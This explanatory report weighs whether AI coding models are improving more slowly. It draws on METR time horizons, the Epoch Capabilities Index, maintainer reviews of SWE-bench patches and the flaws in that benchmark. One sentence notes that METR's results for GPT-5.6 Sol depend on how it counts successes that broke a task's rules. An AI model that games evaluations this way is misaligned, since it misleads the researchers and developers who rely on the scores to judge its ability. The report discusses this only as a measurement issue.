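# Whether AI coding models are improving more slowly, and how far they can speed up software development

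## What does it mean to say that coding models are slowing down?

AI coding models are language models that write, change and check computer programs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others release new ones every few weeks or months, and developers who use them disagree about how much each release adds. In *2x, not 10x*, published in July 2026, the programmer Jacob O'Bryant (2026) estimated that AI had perhaps doubled productivity and guessed that better models alone would not make the gain tenfold. He argued that models had become reliable enough to run in automated loops of writing and checking code, and that further improvement would matter much less. Four months later, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted three turning points in a single year and wrote that software development had "transformed beyond recognition".

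The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because O'Bryant was writing about how useful the next improvement would be to a developer, while Willison was writing mostly about models' new abilities.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model takes in text and produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. It can write a function when a developer requests one, but it cannot open a file or run code by itself, so a person or another program has to pass text between the model and the developer's tools. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Michael Lynch (2026) recalls copying and pasting between his code editor and a chat window until he first tried an agent in February 2025.

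A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file editor, a terminal and a test runner. To fix a bug, it might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text the model receives as input) and runs this loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, although Lynch, like many developers, calls them agents.

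Developers use a model through a harness, so a weak harness can hide improvements in the model. Lynch thinks this is usually the case. When he added passphrase protection to a file-sharing app, a change of about 1,500 lines, the harness OpenCode split the work into ten subtasks and ran them one after another, though he saw no reason they couldn't run at the same time. A better model alone would not have removed that delay.

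A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Coding benchmarks usually score results with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on known inputs and check that it behaves as it should. Suppose an online shop charges postage on orders over £50, which should ship free. The agent receives the shop's code and a description of the fault. When it has finished, the scorer runs the tests. One test places a £60 order and checks that postage is zero. It failed before the change and must now pass. Other tests place smaller orders and check that postage still applies, and these must keep passing. If every test passes, the task counts as solved, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

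Tests like these show how the code behaves on the cases someone thought to include. They don't show whether another programmer could understand the code or safely extend it, which is what concerns O'Bryant. He finds models good at meeting explicit, checkable requirements but poor at judging whether a program could be structured in a more maintainable way. He writes that a working implementation used to mean a task was 80% done, and "now it's more like 20%".

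### Three separate claims

People who say that coding models are slowing down may mean that capability is growing more slowly than before, that each gain matters less to users, or that the amount of delivered software is not increasing. These claims need different evidence.

Benchmark results over time are evidence of how fast models' capabilities are improving. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and none showed a slowdown. A constant pace fitted best on the fourth, WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically.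 Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks.

The claim about usefulness can be true even if capability is accelerating. O'Bryant compares the situation to a staircase: a climber has to be tall enough to manage one step, but being tall enough to take two or three at once makes much less difference. He does not deny that models improved a great deal over the preceding year. His argument assumes that the remaining problems, such as producing maintainable structure and good documentation, are of a different sort from the ones models have been getting better at. This is one developer's hypothesis, which he says is based on his own observations. Willison's experience with Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, suggests otherwise. He reports that its taste almost exactly matches his own, and taste is close to what O'Bryant found missing. If models' judgement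 about code improves along with their ability to pass tests, the staircase analogy is much less convincing.

Delivered software has to be measured by what developers publish and what people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with records of their AI use. Across three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, the cumulative effect was a 180% increase in commits (saved sets of changes to a project), a 50% increase in projects and a 30% increase in releases. Delivered software, measured by releases, therefore grew a sixth as much in percentage terms as coding activity. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

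Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. If those bottlenecks remain, models can improve quickly and developers can feel the benefit every day while output barely increases. O'Bryant expects most near-term productivity gains to come from the industry retooling around models it already has. If so, delivery could keep rising for years after capability stops growing. A small gain in capability can also matter a lot to users if it means that checking a model's work now takes less effort than doing the work by hand.

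### Levels, rates and scales

Coding models are slowing down if their rate of improvement is falling, but much of the evidence in these arguments is about how capable they are at a given moment.

The time horizon shows the difference between the level of models' ability and the rate at which it improves. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which the evaluation group METR proposed the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes. It also measured how fast the leading models' horizon had grown since 2019, and found a doubling time of about seven months.

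The growth rate of models' time horizons can be well established even when the horizons themselves are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's calculation but allows for error in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is largely because multiplying every model's horizon by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them, and the doubling time depends only on those ratios. The rate could still be biased if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

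Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes both kinds of objection. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a large gap in level, but both measures could still be growing fast. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. This objection concerns the rate, but growth can fall short of a forecast without being slower than before, and the data cover only a few months at one company.

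Whether progress appears to be slowing also depends on the chart's scale. Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear scale and equal multiples on a logarithmic one, so on a logarithmic chart steady doubling appears as a straight line and a change of pace appears as a bend. For example, a horizon of 50 minutes that doubles every four months for one year and every seven months for the next would reach 400 minutes after the first year and about 1,300 after the second. On a linear chart, progress seems to speed up, because the horizon grows by 350 minutes in the first year and about 900 in the second. On a logarithmic chart, it slows down, because the horizon grows eightfold in the first year and a little over threefold in the second. Claims about exponential growth therefore need a logarithmic chart.

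Benchmark percentages cause the opposite problem, because they cannot go above 100. If one model solves 80 out of 100 tasks and its successor solves 90, the score has risen by 10 percentage points, successes have risen by an eighth, and failures have halved. The rise in successes matters most to someone counting finished tasks, while someone who spends the day repairing failures has half as many to repair. A later rise from 90% to 95% would halve the failures again but add only 5 points, so a chart of the raw score would appear to flatten. Epoch AI gave the same warning about its own comparison of GPT models, noting that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%.

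### Incremental improvements and step changes

An incremental improvement is a gain in line with the existing trend on a stated measure. A step change is a gain well above that trend, or models becoming able to do a new kind of task reliably. Neither label can be tested without a measure and a trend.

By this definition, an incremental improvement can be very large. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had 36 times the time horizon of GPT-3, and that GPT-5 had 25 times the time horizon of GPT-4. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the second jump was smaller but also took about four months less. In both cases the time horizon doubled roughly every six months. Epoch AI judged both jumps to be consistent with the longer trend, so GPT-5 was an incremental improvement on this measure.

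Willison's turning points may be examples of the other kind of step change, in which models become dependable at a new sort of task. He writes that in November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model whose default result in Claude Code was generally right. From June 2026, by his account, Claude Fable 5 could reach a goal by brute force if it had the right tools, and in the autumn several models became good at 3D modelling and game development. He could not decide whether Fable 5.2 was another turning point or "just another incremental improvement". His hesitation is reasonable, since he was judging from three weeks of unusually productive work and had no trend to compare it with.

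### A short history of slowdown claims

The first big wave of reports of a slowdown came in November 2024 and concerned pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of unlabelled text. Platformer collected them in *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and might not beat earlier models at coding. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg, in a report also carried by NDTV, described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic and pointed to a shortage of new, high-quality human-made training data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall."

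Progress then sped up by another route, as companies put more effort into reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI later found that improvement on its Capabilities Index, a single score computed from many benchmarks, had accelerated by 90%, and dated the change to April 2024, months before the reports appeared. The reports may well have been accurate about pretraining, but they were a poor guide to overall capability.

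The second wave followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described complaints from developers and from users who had lost their favourite older models. New Scientist concluded that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown. Obsolete disputed this in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Gary Marcus, a commentator quoted in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Part of the disappointment came from which earlier models people compared GPT-5 with. The newsletter essay *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* pointed out that the reasoning models o1 and o3, which OpenAI had released since GPT-4, had already delivered much of the improvement. Less than four months after GPT-5, the November releases made coding agents reliable enough for Willison's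 daily work.

In 2026 the doubts shifted from what models can do towards how useful they are in real work. O'Bryant's essay appeared in July, an October headline in The Information, *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, suggested that developers were tiring of new releases, and Naam's critique came out in November. Only a few weeks of evidence has followed so far. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR on 20 November that capabilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, cited data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Such fast switching makes a general loss of interest seem unlikely, though a team can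 switch to a new model without getting much more done.

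## How fast are coding models improving on the main measurements?

How quickly developers switch to new models is weak evidence of how much better those models are. Most arguments about the pace of improvement are based instead on two measurements, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizons of leading models have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, compared with a little over threefold a year since 2019. The newest models' time horizons are harder to estimate because these models succeed on most of METR's long tasks.

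### How METR measures a time horizon

METR chose to measure task length because agents seemed to fail more often from trouble stringing many actions together than from lacking the skill for any single step. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 40 minutes and the other in 90, the task length is the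 square root of 40 × 90, or 60 minutes.

METR then gives the model a harness and runs it six times on every task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check the results, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 1, the curve predicts success on 73% of attempts at 30-minute tasks and 27% at two-hour tasks. It crosses 80% at about 23 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon.

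A model that averages a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can have very different success rates on individual tasks. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who learns which tasks fall into the first group can rely on the model for them well before its average success rate is high.

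The horizon also refers to how long tasks take people, not agents, which usually finish several times faster. METR times people who are new to the project, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelancer, so a two-hour task in its suite might take much less time for someone who already knows the code.

### How the doubling time has changed

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of models released from 2019 onwards was doubling about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year (2^(12/7)). In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at about 4.3 months, which is growth of 7 times a year. By November 2026, the estimate was about 3.6 months, or 10 times a year.

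The first two figures cover different periods, so the drop from seven months to 4.3 is not a simple revision. Between them METR also changed its tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, which left 228. Its results for both sets of tasks show how much the period and the tasks each contribute:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
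| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for new tasks since 2019 uses old results for the three earliest models, which METR did not test again.

Time horizons grew faster in the later periods on both the old and new sets of tasks, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration. They made it look larger, though, by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

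The further drop in doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 is only weak evidence that growth sped up further, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within METR's January confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The 89-day figure would mean about 17-fold growth per year, but it covers a short period and METR gave no confidence interval for it.

The horizons of individual models show how uncertain each point on the trend is. The first five rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR.

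| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

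Doubling times are a fair measure of progress only if each doubling is about as hard as the last. METR's curve assumes this, because it has difficulty for models rise linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose much as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

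This could account for some of the rapid growth after 2023. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the easy stretch, and two years later Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the top of it. But it does not explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, when the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months. The intervals for both models are wide, but growth stayed fast in the range where Fithian's analysis supports METR's assumption.

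### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

METR has few tasks long enough to test the latest models. In the January suite, 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest.

When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, researchers can set a minimum for its horizon but have little evidence of how much longer it might be. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends so far upwards. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

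With so few hard tasks left, choices in the analysis matter more. In a March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR also calculates human times from successful attempts only. When ErnestScribbler also took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail. For some models, the result also depends heavily on how METR counts successes that broke a task's rules, as METR (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

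By the middle of 2026, METR was describing some new models by comparison instead of giving them a horizon. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the results consistent with an advance roughly in line with the trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. That would make Mythos 5 an incremental improvement in the terms used here.

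METR (2026) gave a stronger verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, calling it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. This is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is better than Fable 5.1, but not enough to tell whether the gain was above the trend.

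Most estimates of current horizons are extrapolations. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours for the leading 80% time horizon on 1 September 2026 is a projection from ECI scores and applies to clean, well-specified tasks. His ratio implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, but that figure comes from real work, so the gap is not simply an error in METR's chart. The gap does show that a horizon in hours does not measure how much of an employee's work a model can take over.

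The measurements have risen faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026, her median guess was that the leading 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that she expected it to exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She also doubted that the concept would still make sense at that length. An hour of debugging is hard to divide between people because each action depends on the one before, whereas a month-long project usually splits into parts that several people can work on at once. If agents could divide up large projects well enough, a horizon of about 80 hours might let them make progress on projects of any size.

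Cotra thinks splitting up long projects probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But the possibility is a reason to be careful with forecasts that extend the trend to horizons of months or years. METR defines a task as work that people cannot easily split up, and there may be few such software tasks that take a year.

### METR's update of November 2026

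Kinniment and colleagues addressed the shortage of long tasks and the narrow range of work the tasks covered. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

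In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design a new evaluation of AI models, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models had to rate philosophical arguments, and they did less well than people. METR had included a similar exercise, a dataset of conceptual arguments, among the five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

Newsroom America writes that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Opus 5.5 at designing evaluations as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if the bar is a minimum standard that a design can pass without being good enough for a researcher to use. The rating is the better guide to how the newest models compare with their predecessors, because it is in METR's own words and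 concerns those models.

Models improved noticeably on this task in a year, from a low starting point. Weak results on judgement therefore do not show that it has stopped improving, but we cannot calculate a doubling time from a change in verbal ratings. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

METR found the same weakness in earlier tests. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This matters for software development because a test suite cannot settle some decisions, such as which feature to build. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier and more checkable. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review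 that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and he welcomed METR's move towards testing it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI covers a wider range of tests and does not depend on timing people. It used nearly 40 benchmarks when Epoch AI introduced it. A plain average of the scores would be misleading because most models have results for only some benchmarks, and 80% on an easy benchmark is a lesser achievement than 80% on a hard one.

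Epoch AI instead estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time. A model scores higher for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Results on shared benchmarks put the models on one scale. For example, if an old model has results on benchmarks A and B, and a new one has results on B and C, their scores on B allow a comparison even if A is too easy for the new model and C is too hard for the old one.

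The method resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics for working out people's abilities from their answers to exam questions. Epoch AI gave the standard formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. For the ECI, Epoch AI draws the same kind of S-shaped curve for each benchmark to show the score it expects from a model with a given ECI.

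On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a discrimination of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, and one with an ability of 160 would score 73%. A 10-point gain in ability from 190 to 200 would raise the score only from 98% to 99%. The index can keep rising after a benchmark has levelled off, as long as other benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the models.

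Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero. A model that scores 166 is not 2.5% more capable than one that scores 162. On the imaginary benchmark, a four-point ECI lead would raise a model's score by about 10 percentage points where models score around 50%, and by less than one percentage point near the top.

Epoch AI matched its mathematics index to the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, a gain of 20 points in 14 months. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached at least 166, a further gain of at least 16 points in a similar time. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's scores change as it revises the index, but the trend looks more like continued improvement than a plateau.

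The revisions are large enough to affect rankings. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). By 23 October 2026, its score in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) was 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A two-point gap between models is no bigger than this revision. Epoch AI has also adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

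### Scores for software engineering

Epoch AI also calculates a score for software engineering. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored lower on the general index but reached 167 in software engineering. Someone who used the general index to choose between them for coding would have picked the model with weaker results on coding benchmarks.

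This was typical of Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general scores would suggest. A new leader on the general index may therefore be no better at coding than the previous one. A user who moved from Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra could reasonably have seen no improvement in coding, even though the top score on the general index had risen.

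The software score is less useful than the time horizon for measuring how fast coding ability is growing. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a mathematics score of 160 means the model performs on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Software scores work the same way. They place a model's coding relative to the usual pattern among models, so if all models improved twice as fast at coding as at everything else, their software scores would not show it. The scores can still show which model is stronger at coding.

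Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top two places on the general index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An earlier round in October, with 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, had the same result. As with METR's open-ended tasks, the models with the leading benchmark scores did not produce work that an expert would accept.

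### Has progress sped up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The three were the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, and the fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2. Epoch compared how well eight curves fit each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which represents a constant pace. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third allowed a single bend at whatever point best fit the data. The other five grew steeper over time in different ways, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

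Epoch AI fitted the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where an upward-bending curve means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve's predictions. It fitted the curve only to models released up to a cut-off date, initially January 2024 for the time horizon, and measured the curve's errors in predicting later models. Then it added the next model and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off. The broad conclusions held under four ways of choosing and preparing the data.

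The two-line curve predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved about two to three times as fast. This suggests that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady pace. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the test cannot rule out a pace that is still increasing. The two possibilities lead to similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones for several years ahead.

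The two-line curve also had an advantage, because Epoch AI fitted it using both the dates and which models were reasoning models, while the smooth curves used only the dates. The "reasoning model" label covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, so the test is much better evidence of when the pace changed than of why.

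Epoch AI's analysis was less thorough as a test for a slowdown. It did not allow the five steepening curves to bend downwards, so only the two curves made of separate line segments could have represented a falling rate. A marked slowdown would probably have produced a flatter second line, and no such line appeared. The data end in April 2026, when the time horizon was already becoming unreliable, so detecting any change of pace since then would require other evidence.

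The three measures that accelerated are not independent either, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight restrictions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace harder to detect.

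## Why do some tests show little or no improvement?

Models improved at a constant pace on WeirdML V2, but their results on several other tests look worse. Open-source maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes a leading benchmark's tests, and one analysis of their decisions found no improvement after early 2025. The record score on that benchmark rose by only six percentage points in the six months to February 2026.

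A disappointing result can mean that models are improving slowly, that they still perform poorly on that kind of work even if they are improving quickly, or that the test can no longer measure improvement. Most of these results have one of the last two explanations. The case for a real slowdown rests mainly on data from five models, the newest released in September 2025.

### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

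SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent a bug report or feature request, and the agent's patch (its set of changes to the code) succeeds if it passes a test suite. In a real project, maintainers (the people who look after it) decide which proposed changes, called pull requests or PRs, to merge.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares passing the benchmark's tests with being accepted by a project's maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of its tasks. The patches came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025, and most had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and METR did not tell them which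 patches were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even code that was good enough for the real project often failed this review. To allow for that, METR divided each model's merge rate, the share of its patches that maintainers would accept, by 68%. A model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below test scores on average. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

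METR also converted the results into time horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The drop from 50 minutes to 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from applying a stricter standard to the same model's work, not from a decline over time. The horizons are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. They also can't be compared with the horizons from METR's own task suite, where GPT-5 reached 3.6 hours.

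This is strong evidence that the models performed poorly by the maintainers' standard, but it doesn't show that they couldn't meet it. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

The study is much less informative about the rate of improvement, and METR considers it only weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores. Adjusted merge rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly, but the standard error was more than half that difference. When METR counted only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

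### Did merge rates stop rising in 2025?

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* makes a much stronger claim from the same data. It argues that merge rates had not increased since early 2025, and that models had therefore not improved at programming for over a year.

The post compares three ways of describing the five merge rates: a gentle upward slope, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a flat line. It tests them with leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model, fits each description to the other four, predicts the missing merge rate, and repeats this for every model. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better. Its square root gives the typical size of an error.

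| Description of merge rates | Brier score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Upward slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 percentage points |
| Single step | 0.0117 | 10.8 percentage points |
| Flat line | 0.0100 | 10.0 percentage points |

The flat line predicted best, but that should make us suspicious of the test. A flat line implies no improvement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet METR saw a large increase in accepted patches between those two models. Entropic Thoughts also suggests there may have been a step up then. If a line that misses a large increase can score best on this test, the test could easily miss a smaller increase later on.

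Cross-validation with so few results favours flat lines. When it leaves out the first or last model, a sloping line has to extend past the remaining four, and one unusual result can tilt it a long way but would barely move a flat line. With five evenly spaced results, a flat line will predict better on average unless the true total rise is more than about 1.7 times the typical random error in each result. With 95 tasks, chance alone could easily put an adjusted merge rate off by 7 points. In that case, a flat line would tend to predict better even if the real rise were as much as about 12 points.

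The choice of models also makes a trend harder to see. The sample includes both Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and its larger Opus models, so the models differ in size as well as age. GPT-5 is the only model from another company, and METR found that it wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models. Because it is the second-newest of the five, it pulls down the end of the trend.

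Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 make a fairer comparison because they are the same company's mid-sized models, released seven months apart. The horizon rose from 6 to 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard. That is a modest improvement, and the estimates are too rough to calculate a growth rate.

Merge rates can also hide progress, because a patch that fails to fix the bug and a patch that fixes it in poor style both count as rejections. METR found that the merge rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. A developer could probably repair those patches much faster.

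The most serious problem is that the data since early 2025 cover about seven months, not over a year, and stop before Claude Opus 4.5, the first of Willison's turning points. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges reports of a jump after the data end, but replies that people also reported jumps throughout 2025, and merge rates didn't confirm them. This is a good reason to be wary of impressions, but it isn't evidence about the later models, and the claim about 2025 depends on the same five results. METR's data are compatible with no improvement for part of 2025, as the re-analysis shows, but also with a moderate rise.

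### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen well below 100% if some of the tasks are faulty, as they are in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct problems in the original SWE-bench, which had appeared a year earlier. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and OpenAI kept 500. Agents don't see the tests used to judge their patches.

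Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first, then slowed. METR puts the leading models of early 2025 at 40% to 52%. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record was 74.9% by around August, but only 80.9% six months later. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for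 features that the description did not request.

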